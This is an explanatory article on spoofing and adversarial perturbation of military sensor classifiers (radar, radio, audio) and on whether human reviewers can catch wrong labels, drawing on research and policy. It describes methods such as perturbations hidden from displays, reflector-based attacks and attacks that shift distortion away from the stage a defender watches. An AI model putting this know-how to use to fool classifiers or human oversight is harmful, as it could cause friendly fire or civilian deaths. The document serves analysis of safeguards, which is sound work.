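# What people can check when radar, radio, sonar or track data has been spoofed

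## From sensor signal to screen

Armed forces identify distant objects they cannot see by using radar through cloud and darkness, radio receivers over long distances, and sonar under water. These sensors often produce more data than people can go through in the time they have, so software does much of the sorting. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds or labels targets in sensor data. Most recent versions contain a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to assign each new input to a category such as "truck" or "tank". A human reviewer may then have to confirm or reject the label.

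Sensor data are long tables of numbers that nobody can read directly, so the reviewer works from a rendering, which is the picture, plot, sound or symbol that software makes from the data for a person to inspect. An opponent who wants the label to be wrong has a reason to create a manipulated input by altering those numbers or whatever produces them. Whether the reviewer can catch the error depends a good deal on what information the software kept in the rendering.

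### The path of one reading

Suppose an aircraft carrying synthetic aperture radar (SAR) flies past a tank in a field. SAR combines echoes gathered along the flight path into a detailed image. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The radar transmits a series of identical pulses. Each pulse reflects off the tank and the ground around it, and the echo arrives after a delay equal to twice the distance divided by the speed of light. The receiver removes the carrier frequency from the echo and samples what remains. The samples form a table whose two axes are time within each pulse and position along the flight path. An algorithm focuses the table into an image whose pixels are complex numbers, and the last step keeps only the magnitude of each pixel.

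A complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers, written a + bi. You can picture it as an arrow on squared paper that runs a squares to the right and b squares up. The arrow's length, √(a² + b²), is the magnitude, which gives the strength of the echo. Its direction is the phase, which is how far through its cycle the wave was when it arrived. Radio receivers store signals in the same form, as pairs of numbers called I/Q samples.

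Radio receivers and sonar that only listens record the energy that a transmitter or a ship's propeller gives off, without sending a pulse first. Sampling, processing and use then follow in the same order as in systems that do send a pulse.

After processing, one copy of the data goes to the classifier and another to the screen, and the two may differ. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, a project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) gave their classifier pixel magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, shifted and stretched so that most values fell between −1 and 1. A typical screen accepts 256 levels of grey. Other classifiers use complex pixels, which include phase; *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) lists one built for mapping land cover. The European Space Agency (ESA)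 supplies its Sentinel-1 radar recordings both as complex samples that preserve phase and as detected images that have lost it. A team could train a classifier on the complex samples, show reviewers the detected images, and truthfully say that both came from the same observation.

### Many readings, one picture

A rendering is a many-to-one mapping: different data can produce the same display, so nobody can work backwards from the display to the data.

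If one pixel holds the complex value 3 + 4i and another holds −3 − 4i, both have magnitude 5, because √(3² + 4²) = √((−3)² + (−4)²) = 5. Their phases differ by 180°, but an image that shows only magnitude gives both pixels the same grey.

In the signal model that Goodwin and colleagues use, the phase of an echo turns through a full circle each time the distance to the reflector grows by half a wavelength, so an increase of a quarter of a wavelength reverses the sign of the echo's complex value. At 16.7 GHz, a frequency used for fine-resolution SAR, a quarter of a wavelength is about 4.5 millimetres. If a single reflector dominated the pixel, moving it that much farther from the radar would change the pixel's value from 3 + 4i to −3 − 4i without changing the picture.

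Displaying radar data also loses some magnitude information. According to *SAR Image Scaling, Dynamic Range, Radiometric Calibration, and Display* (Doerry, 2019), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, a fine-resolution radar scene can span 115 decibels from the noise floor to the brightest target. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power, so that is a ratio of roughly 300 billion to one. By the figures Doerry cites, a person can perceive only about 30 to 40 decibels within one picture, or between a thousand and ten thousand to one. Software therefore has to compress the range of magnitudes to display the scene.

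One of the report's recipes for doing so shows how much can disappear. The stored magnitude p runs from 0 to 65,535 and the grey level P from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The recipe sets

P = 255 × √p ÷ (3 × the median of √p)

and cuts off anything above 255. In the report's sample image, of a fenced compound in the New Mexico desert, the median magnitude is 58. The formula then reaches full white at p = 9 × 58 = 522. Every pixel from 522 up to 65,535 comes out in the same white, although the echoes at the two ends of that range differ in power by a factor of nearly 16,000. The recipe has a good reason behind it, since most of the scene lies at the dark end and the stretch brings out faint detail in the ground.

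Other curves merge other values. A logarithmic curve with Doerry's scale factor clips nothing at the top, but the image may look washed out. The report is an academic study and describes no fielded system, so operational screens may well use different settings. Any curve that maps 65,536 possible values to 256 greys must give some of them the same grey. A reviewer with a contrast control can recover differences among the bright pixels while losing differences among the dark ones, but cannot recover the phase.

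If nobody has tampered with the data, the reviewer loses little by not seeing the phase. The phases in a single SAR image are typically spread evenly over all angles, so a picture of them would look like static. The missing phase matters somewhat more if an opponent may have altered the data. If the opponent changed only what the rendering drops, the image on the screen would stay the same, but a classifier that takes complex pixels would receive a different input. This follows from the arithmetic, but it is harder to say whether anyone could make such an alteration in the field. That depends on where the opponent can get at the data.

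### Jamming, spoofing, decoys and adversarial perturbations

Jamming hides the true signal. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) defines it by its purpose, which is to prevent or reduce an enemy's effective use of the electromagnetic spectrum. For example, a transmitter can jam a radar by flooding its frequency band with noise until the radar can no longer pick out the tank's echo.

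Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. For example, a transmitter might imitate navigation satellites so that a ship's receiver computes a position miles from the ship. The doctrine's glossary has no entry for spoofing. Its nearest term is "electromagnetic intrusion", the deliberate insertion of energy into transmission paths to deceive operators or cause confusion.

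A decoy is a false object, such as a dummy tank with metal fittings. The radar receives a real echo from the dummy and measures it accurately. The mistake comes when a person or a program concludes that the dummy is a tank.

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a particular kind of model give a wrong output. Goodwin and colleagues give the standard definition, in which the perturbation is a change r, smaller than some limit ε, to an input x that the model f classifies correctly, such that f(x + r) differs from f(x). An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the model's error, then change all of them slightly. The usual example is a picture of a tank whose pixels are adjusted slightly so that the network outputs "truck". According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), people still recognise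 such an image as belonging to its original class. A perturbation has to work only on the model, unlike a dummy tank, which has to look like a tank to whoever or whatever examines it.

These categories overlap in some cases. Chaff, the thin metallic strips that aircraft release to return confusing echoes, can hide an aircraft or create a false target, and the doctrine's definition of jamming covers reflected as well as transmitted energy. Research on SAR classifiers has added a newer overlap. Lemeire and colleagues use corner reflectors, sets of three metal plates that return a strong, localised echo and might be used in a decoy. An optimisation program chooses each reflector's position and tilt to raise a classifier's error, which makes the arrangement an adversarial perturbation built from hardware. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, the simulated attack reached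 a fooling rate of 69.1%.

### Three points at which an opponent can act

An opponent can change the scene, the signal on its way to the sensor, or the digital record, and each change requires a different kind of access.

To change the scene, the opponent needs access to the ground around the object, suitable materials and enough time. This is often easy because the object is the opponent's own vehicle, and it doesn't require breaking into a computer. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) proposes placing a few reflecting objects near the target so that the radar images them together. But as *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) points out, the change must still work after the victim's own sensor has imaged it, and the opponent may not know that sensor's resolution or imaging mode. Earlier designs also assumed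 that the attacker knew the angle from which the radar would look. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption but still assumed that the attacker knows the radar's technical specifications. They also report that all published attacks of this type on SAR classifiers have only been simulated, with none validated in a test flight. An ordinary dummy vehicle, by contrast, requires no knowledge of any model.

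To interfere with the signal path, an opponent needs a transmitter within reach of the receiver, on the right frequency, with the right timing and enough power. They don't need access to the object or the victim's computers. Goodwin and colleagues simulated this kind of interference by adding a computed perturbation to the received radar signal before the software formed an image from it, which they considered more realistic than editing pixels. Their targets were simulated cones, cylinders and similar shapes, and the perturbation existed only inside the computer, so they did not test whether a real transmitter could deliver it. Some proposals fall between changing the scene and interfering with the signal path. They use panels that change their reflection in response to the incoming pulse, a technology that Lemeire and colleagues describe as still developing.

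The digital record means the stored samples, the image file, or the data on their way to the classifier. An opponent can change it only with write access to a file, network link or program, or through a service that accepts outside inputs. The opponent can then set every pixel exactly and need not obey the physics of radar. The first attacks on SAR classifiers in the research literature changed the digital record.

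NIST classifies attacks separately by what the attacker knows and what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. An attacker with a complete copy of a classifier may still have no access to the victim's files, and can then only use reflectors or a transmitter.

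A change to the scene or the signal path happens before the data is split between the classifier and the screen, so it enters both copies, though rendering may then remove it. A change to the digital record can happen after the split, so the classifier may receive an altered image while the reviewer sees a clean one, or the other way round.

### How much interpretation comes before the reviewer

Displays differ in how much of the work of interpretation is over by the time a person looks.

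A camera frame leaves more of the interpretation to the viewer than the other displays do, but it is still a processed image. In an ordinary colour camera, each point on the sensor records only one colour, through a filter. Software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring points, balances the colours, adjusts the brightness curve, sharpens edges and usually compresses the file. Different patterns of light can therefore produce the same frame. The camera's main advantage is that people have a lifetime of practice at recognising objects by reflected light.

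A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image is a map of a place, but its brightness shows how strongly things reflect radar, which few people have practice reading. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* gives the example of a bridge. Echoes reach the radar by several routes, some after bouncing more than once, so one bridge appears as several bright lines that a viewer may mistake for several narrow bridges.

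Software makes a spectrogram by measuring signal strength at each frequency over short stretches of the recording and plotting the results over time. The plot contains no likeness of an object, so the viewer has to infer the source from which frequencies were present and when. Placing the spectrogram after the SAR image is a judgement call. A SAR image generally takes more computation, but it retains the layout of the scene.

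A track symbol gives a reviewer the least to check. A track is a system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity, which software builds by linking successive detections, often from several sensors. The screen may show only a small mark on a map, with a shape or colour that stands for "hostile" or "friendly". The same mark can come from three sensors in close agreement or from one doubtful detection with an identity carried over from an hour ago. To judge what the object is without relying on the machine's label, the reviewer would have to open the data behind the symbol.

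## Spotting the manipulation and spotting the wrong answer

A reviewer who checks a machine's label has to notice if somebody altered the input and if the label is wrong. These are separate tasks, and a person can succeed at one and fail at the other.

Suppose an opponent alters a photograph of a tank too slightly for anyone to see, and the classifier labels it "bus". The reviewer sees a tank and rejects the label. They don't know that anyone tampered with the photograph, and they may blame an ordinary software fault. The check still works because the reviewer has an independent reading, meaning their own judgement of what the object is, made without relying on the classifier's label.

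A reviewer can also spot the manipulation without being able to spot a wrong answer. If noise covers half of a radar image, the reviewer can tell that something is interfering with the radar but not what lies underneath. They know not to trust the label but can't supply a better one. With a good dummy tank, the reviewer may miss both the manipulation and the wrong answer, since the image looks normal and the label "tank" fits what it shows.

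Someone who notices only that the label "bus" is wrong will correct it and move on to the next picture, but someone who recognises the manipulation has a reason to doubt everything else from the same sensor that day, including the labels that looked right.

### Why attackers keep the change small

An attacker who could change the input without limit would have nothing to prove. They could swap the photograph of the tank for a photograph of a bus, and the classifier would be correct to output "bus". Researchers therefore cap the size of the change, which is the purpose of the limit ε in the definition that Goodwin and colleagues give. The usual measure of size is a p-norm. If r₁, r₂, …, rₙ are the changes to the n numbers in the input, then

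‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + … + |rₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The larger p is, the more the biggest changes dominate the result. The ∞-norm is the limit as p goes to infinity, and it equals the largest single change.

One attacker could alter a four-pixel picture by raising the first pixel by 3 grey levels and lowering the second by 4. Another could raise all four pixels by 2.

| Change to the four pixels | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
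|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 | 2 |

By the 1-norm the first attacker made the smaller change, and by the other two norms the second attacker did.

None of these numbers measures what a person sees. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, raising every pixel by 2 levels gives a 2-norm of √(10,000 × 4) = 200, and so does raising a single pixel by 200 levels. Hardly anyone would notice the first change, but the second would show up as a bright dot.

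The cap is meant to ensure that the picture still shows a tank, because otherwise "bus" would not be an error, and to keep people from noticing the change. These aims match the reviewer's two tasks. A small norm doesn't guarantee either result, but it makes both fairly likely for a clear photograph of a large object, which may be why the convention has lasted.

With radar, the norm is a worse guide to what a reviewer will notice, because it applies to the stored numbers while the reviewer sees a rendering. Under the display recipe in Doerry's report, with the sample image's median magnitude of 58, raising a pixel's stored value from 0 to 20 takes it from black to a grey level of about 50, which is visibly lighter. Raising another pixel from 1,000 to 61,000 is a change 3,000 times as large, but it doesn't show on the screen because both values are displayed as white. Researchers who attack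 SAR classifiers disagree about whether their changes need to be subtle, and some radio researchers have replaced the p-norm with their own measures.

### The objection from audio research

The most direct criticism of the convention comes from work on sound. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, studied software that recognises people by their voices, which some banks use to authenticate customers. Earlier attackers had mostly tried to make their changes inaudible. Travers and colleagues argue that inaudibility was a poor stand-in for being hard to detect.

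They object first that it treats all listeners alike. Whether someone hears a change depends on their training, equipment, the volume and how hard they are concentrating. Nobody can test every combination or show that a change is inaudible in general. They also object that a defender can use instruments as well as ears.

A frequency analysis of any physical sound has two halves that mirror each other. An attacker who directly edits the spectrogram breaks that symmetry, and Travers and colleagues caught every attack of this kind with one line of code. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but this takes a larger change and more computing. The same code would not work on a radio receiver's I/Q samples, because they are complex numbers and their frequency analysis need not be symmetric.

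In another example, making an attack harder for people to hear also made it easier for a machine to filter out. One published method hides its changes between 7 and 8 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive. Telephone and recording equipment removes most of the sound in that band anyway, so a defender can filter it out and lose very little. Travers and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of this attack on 150 voice clips, after which the classifier named the right speaker in 31.3% of them. Filtering out everything above 7 kHz raised that figure to 79.3%, and filtering out everything above 6.5 kHz raised it to 92%.

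One proposed alternative to inaudibility is plausibility. A clip is plausible if people trained to recognise abnormal inputs believe it could have come from a natural source, such as a customer on a bad line. This standard is easier for an attacker to meet, and it fits the reviewer's situation better. A change is imperceptible if nobody can tell the altered clip from the original, but a reviewer never has the original. They have to decide from one version whether it looks or sounds like something their sensor would produce.

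Travers and colleagues tested plausibility on online crowd workers. Each worker heard six practice clips with the correct ratings, then rated 30 more as normal, abnormal or unsure. Of 150 workers, 119 passed the attention checks. One attack hides a command inside a song, and its designers had worked hard to keep people from recognising the command. The workers still rated this attack abnormal 93.7% of the time.

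The same workers rated genuine but noisy recordings abnormal 46.22% of the time. A bank that acted on their ratings would turn away nearly half of the genuine customers who called on noisy lines. The workers were also a stand-in for the expert listeners the argument is about. Nobody asked them who was speaking, so the experiment measures how well people spot an alteration, but not whether they would notice that a speaker had been misidentified.

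Travers and colleagues designed an attack that limits the change to both the sound and the spectrogram. Compared with an ordinary attack that did equal damage to the classifier's accuracy, it changed the sound about 1.25 times as much and the spectrogram half as much. With any sensor whose data passes through several stages, an attacker can therefore move the disturbance away from whichever stage the defender watches. A reviewer checking one stage can learn very little from a small norm that a paper reports at another.

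### What people see in adversarial photographs

NIST states that people still recognise the original class of an adversarial image. This is roughly right for photographs, but there are exceptions, and they have become more serious over time.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool several image classifiers at once. They showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second and made them choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on these than on control photographs with the same perturbation added upside down, so the specific pattern, and not just the added noise, caused some of the mistakes. In 2018 it was reasonable to think that people made these mistakes because they saw the photographs so briefly, and that a longer look would prevent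 them.

That explanation doesn't account for later evidence. *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments without the time limit. People saw two altered versions of one photograph, for instance of a vase, and were asked which looked more like a cat. Neither did, but people chose the version that the researchers had altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

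The finding shows that a change too small to notice can still influence a person, so failing to see an alteration doesn't prove that it had no effect. But the effect was limited, because the question forced a choice, and a person swayed by the change would still have said "vase" if asked what the picture showed.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, found a much larger effect. Perturbations computed on ordinary image classifiers hardly changed what people reported seeing, but those computed on classifiers trained to resist attack often changed the reported category, even though they were also small by the usual measure. The researchers could also steer people towards a category of their choice. This is probably because a classifier trained this way relies on features closer to the ones people use, so a perturbation that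 fools it is more likely to fool a person. An attacker who expects a human reviewer would have a motive to use such a model.

Other studies test whether people can guess a machine's mistakes. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments on five sets of images and found that people could often pick out the label the machine had given. In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and the machine was weaker and depended heavily on which other labels were offered. Whether people can guess the label matters less to a reviewer, because someone who sees why the software might have said "bus" can still see a tank.

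These experiments used pictures of everyday things, which most people have seen thousands of times, and none asked people to confirm or reject a machine's label for a military target. Their results are probably close to the best that a reviewer of unfamiliar sensor data could achieve.

### Four premises behind human review

The argument for human review as a safeguard against manipulated input rests on four premises.

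1. The reviewer sees the evidence that shows what the object is.
2. The reviewer can read that evidence without the machine.
3. The change that misled the machine does not mislead the reviewer.
4. The reviewer has time to object, and the objection stops the action.

If all the premises are true, the reviewer will catch the wrong label without having to notice the manipulation. The argument is very attractive because the reviewer doesn't need to know anything about attacks on classifiers. But the reviewer does need to make an independent reading, and the type of display largely determines whether they can.

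The argument is strongest for a photograph. If the tank is near and well lit, the picture contains enough information for most soldiers to identify it unaided. The experiments above suggest that perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers rarely change how people identify the object, while those computed on attack-resistant classifiers sometimes do. The picture may not contain enough information at long range, where the tank may cover only a few dozen pixels, or if the opponent can alter the copy that goes to the screen.

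People also misread what they see when nobody has altered it. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

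A **SAR chip** is a small cut-out of a SAR image centred on one suspected target. The display has already lost some of the data, and the chip also leaves out the surroundings, such as the road the vehicle drove in on, so the first premise holds only in part. The second is more doubtful, because few people can name a vehicle from its radar echoes. An experienced analyst may be able to, but experiments are needed to measure how well.

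If the reviewer cannot read the chip, the third premise doesn't matter, because the opponent doesn't need to mislead someone who has no opinion. The reviewer will see a patch of bright dots labeled "truck" and rely mostly on the label. If the reviewer can read the chip, the outcome depends on the attack. A slight change to the pixels may not affect their reading. The metal reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues simulated would add bright points, which could reveal the attack or spoil the pattern the reviewer was relying on.

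A track symbol shows only the software's conclusion, so a reviewer has no underlying data to read independently. If a false signal makes the software classify a track as hostile, the map will show a hostile symbol, and a reviewer who relies on it will make the same mistake. The reviewer can still ask whether the speed is reasonable for that kind of aircraft, whether anyone was expecting a flight on that route, or whether the pilot answers the radio. These questions are useful, but the answers come from outside the symbol and take time to collect.

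The fourth premise is time, which depends more on the operation than on the display. Cummings puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for a person paying perfect attention. That is one reason armed forces let some defences against rockets fire automatically. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey cites the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. He blames the requirement that operators veto a launch quickly. In such a system the missile launches unless somebody intervenes, so a reviewer who is still undecided has in effect approved the shot.

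Even with plenty of time, reviewers can miss errors in the evidence. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings points out that planners usually prepare strikes on buildings days or weeks ahead, with teams of analysts and lawyers. Here the coordinates were wrong, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers did not catch the mistake. Nobody was trying to deceive them, but an opponent who planted an error in data that all the reviewers share could get it past them in the same way.

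### What the policies ask of the person

Official texts rely on human judgement a good deal and tend not to spell out what the person must be able to see.

The main American text, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this by choosing an area and a type of target before launch, and nobody would then look at each label. An article in War on the Rocks defends that approach, arguing that talk of a human "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have, and that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

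According to the Department of Defense's summary of its 2023 directive, the department relies on judgement but also requires a weapon system to have demonstrated reliable performance under realistic conditions. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the original 2012 version, which already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets.

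It is unclear how long the current wording will last or whether it has already been replaced. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the most recent update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, and puts the deadline at 3 September. The key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", may survive in any case. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has put it into its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

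Practice may be moving away from having a person review every label. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current systems, but it looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But a person monitoring many actions started by software has less time to check each label than a person who starts the actions.

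US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department that June how it was balancing rapid adoption against foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, the danger that concerns reviewers most. This is a better question than whether a human is in the loop, because such manipulation may deceive the human too.

America's allies use similar phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several, including Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

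Sharkey's guidelines, written as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), are much more specific. They set five conditions for a commander or operator, who should: have full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, be able to perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. Full awareness of the target area covers the first two premises of the safeguard argument, and the time to deliberate and means of stopping cover the fourth. No condition addresses the third, which concerns the possibility that the change that misled the machine also misleads the person.

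Sharkey also ranks five levels of control, from a human who deliberates about each target to a weapon that selects and attacks on its own. At the middle level, a program picks a target and a person approves it. A reviewer who confirms or rejects a label is in the same position. Sharkey calls this level unacceptable because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. He cites Cummings's experiment on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators with this level of control were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. If that holds more widely, the machine's label can weaken the independent reading a person would otherwise have had.

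*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the interface as the operator's window on the machine. When someone operates a weapon from far away, the interface is also their window on the weapon's surroundings. Puscas identifies three ways to exercise control: limits on the weapon, limits on where people use it, and human supervision during use. Only supervision depends on someone reading a display correctly. A rule that a weapon may strike only inside a certain valley will still protect the next town if an opponent has fooled both the classifier and the reviewer, unless the opponent has also fooled the weapon's navigation.

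One remedy she discusses is a dashboard that shows how the AI reached its conclusion. She considers such efforts important but warns that the complexity they add can itself compromise human control. They also don't provide an independent reading, because an explanation of why the software labeled something "hostile" still starts from data the opponent may have altered.

Negotiators at the UN have adopted similar wording. Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has met on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling Text*, contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, law lecturer Elliot Winter examines the April 2026 version, in which the chair asked for a responsible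 chain of command, foreseeable effects, fixed mission parameters, timely deactivation and a defined area of operation. Winter thinks it should also say how far an operator can intervene. Deactivation would let an operator switch the weapon off, but it would not help them correct a wrong label.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations preparatory committee. That consensus did not settle what the wording requires. Türkiye stated, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to judgement and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

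The talks then moved to a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. For at least the next two years, each country's armed forces will therefore mostly decide what a reviewer gets to see and how long they have to look.

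### Certifying the system instead

Cummings thinks that people who demand meaningful human control are asking for the wrong thing. Nobody has settled what the phrase means. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, but that person may be 4,000 miles from the target. It could also mean that a person watches the weapon's camera until impact and can still call off the strike. But that person would be under great stress and have very little time to take in a lot of information, which is when people make mistakes. She would ask for meaningful human certification instead.

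Her proposal has two layers. In the first, people decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions, as they already do for strikes on buildings. In the second, the weapon's makers and buyers prove through rigorous testing that it identifies targets better than humans would in similar circumstances, and safeguard it against cyberattack. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She believes the Tomahawk missile already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. For moving targets, she wrote in 2019 that image classifiers fell far short and that human control was necessary in the meantime. Image classifiers have improved a great deal since then, but her standard compares the weapon with people, so it doesn't depend on how good the technology was in 2019.

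Cummings argues persuasively that last-minute review is weak, and the track symbol shows this even more clearly than her own examples. Her proposal has more trouble with deception. After a test is over, an opponent can look for conditions that the testers didn't think of. Cummings concedes that engineers do not know how to predict when a classifier will misidentify something, and an opponent with a copy of the model can search for those cases by computer. Whether a classifier is better than humans could also depend on the input. It might beat people on ordinary photographs but lose badly on photographs altered to fool it, so a certificate based on ordinary photographs could lead an army to remove the human reviewer in the very cases where one would have helped.

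Testers could partly close this gap by including manipulated inputs in the trials and by testing the reviewer along with the software. They could give people the real display, the real time limit and a known share of wrong labels, then count how many of those labels they catch. Human review has so far not had to meet the kind of proof that Cummings wants from machines, and there is no obvious reason to exempt it.

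## Synthetic aperture radar images

The physics of how radar forms SAR images makes them hard to read and also limits what an opponent can do to them.

### How the radar separates one point from another

A SAR image needs fine detail in two directions, away from the radar and along its flight path. Lemeire and colleagues simulated an airborne SAR.

Each of its pulses lasts 5 millionths of a second, and radio waves travel 1,500 metres in that time. Because a pulse goes out and comes back, the echoes of two objects overlap at the receiver unless one object is at least 750 metres farther away than the other. The radar gets round this by sweeping its frequency steadily during the pulse, which engineers call a chirp. Software slides a copy of the chirp along the recording, and the two match closely only at the delay of a real echo. The smallest difference in distance that the radar can then resolve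 is

c ÷ 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the sweep. For a sweep of 591 MHz this comes to about 25 centimetres.

Along the flight path, the radar relies on its own movement. As the aircraft flies past, its distance to each point on the ground shrinks and then grows again. Two neighbouring points go through this at slightly different times, so the phases of their echoes change in different sequences. Software takes each position in turn, works out the sequence that a reflector there would produce, and adds up the pulses that fit. To separate points a distance δ apart, at range R and wavelength λ, the aircraft has to fly about

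λR ÷ 2δ

To show 30-centimetre detail at 4,500 metres with a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, the radar must collect data along about 230 metres of flight. The simulated aircraft flies at 50 metres per second and sends 1,200 pulses a second, so one image takes nearly five seconds and about 5,600 pulses. The calculation assumes that nothing on the ground moves in that time, so a moving vehicle appears smeared or in the wrong place.

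### Why the picture misleads the eye

People tend to misread SAR images because they interpret brightness as light. According to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR*, an introduction to the technique, calm water and other smooth surfaces look black because they reflect the pulse away from the radar. A paved road can therefore look like a river. Rough surfaces scatter some of the pulse back and look brighter, especially when wet.

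Even a perfectly uniform field looks grainy in a radar image, an effect called speckle. Each pixel covers many stalks and stones, each of which returns an echo with its own phase. Two equal echoes carry four times the power of one if they arrive in step, and cancel if they arrive exactly out of step. With many small reflectors in every pixel, the chance that a pixel's power exceeds k times the average is e⁻ᵏ. About 5% of the pixels in a uniform field therefore have more than three times the average power, which is about 500 pixels in an image of 100 by 100. Because speckle comes from the reflectors on the ground rather than a fault in the receiver, a second flight along exactly the same path would produce nearly the same grain. Software can reduce speckle by averaging, but the image loses detail.

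Tall objects seem to lean towards the radar. Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* explains this effect, called layover. The pulse reaches the top of a tall feature before it reaches the base, so the top's echo arrives first and the image shows the top nearer to the radar than it is. Behind the feature lies a radar shadow, which is ground that the pulse cannot reach. Both effects depend on the angle between the beam and the vertical. For a point 2 metres above flat ground, roughly the height of a tank's turret, simple trigonometry gives these values:

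| Angle of the beam from vertical | Shift of the point towards the radar | Length of its shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |
| 75° | 0.5 m | 7.5 m |

The same tank can therefore have a short shadow and a badly displaced turret in one image, and a long shadow and a turret almost in place in another.

The brightest parts of a vehicle are usually a few small points. Buildings, bridges and other man-made objects tend to act as corner reflectors and appear as bright spots, as the Alaska Satellite Facility explains, and buildings aligned with the flight direction are very bright. These points appear and disappear as the viewing angle changes. In one scene that Lemeire and colleagues simulated, a reflector is visible from a bearing of 148° but not from 159°, where a different reflector has appeared. Someone who had memorized the first image could easily mistake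 the second for another vehicle.

*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* calls adversarial examples innate to SAR. That stretches the term, since nobody computed these images to fool a model, but they do confuse an untrained reviewer before any opponent has done anything.

### What a trained analyst can read

In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim, Han and colleagues divide a SAR chip into three regions: the target, its shadow, and the speckled background. A trained analyst can use all three. The shadow points away from the radar, so it shows which side of the vehicle the pulses hit and therefore which parts should be bright. Its length gives the vehicle's height if the analyst knows the beam's angle, and its outline may show a turret or gun barrel that the bright points hide.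 Because each pixel covers a known distance, the analyst can measure the hull in metres. The arrangement of the bright points gives some indication of where the corners and flat plates are, and the background may show wheel tracks or a road. The next section covers experiments on how often analysts get the answer right.

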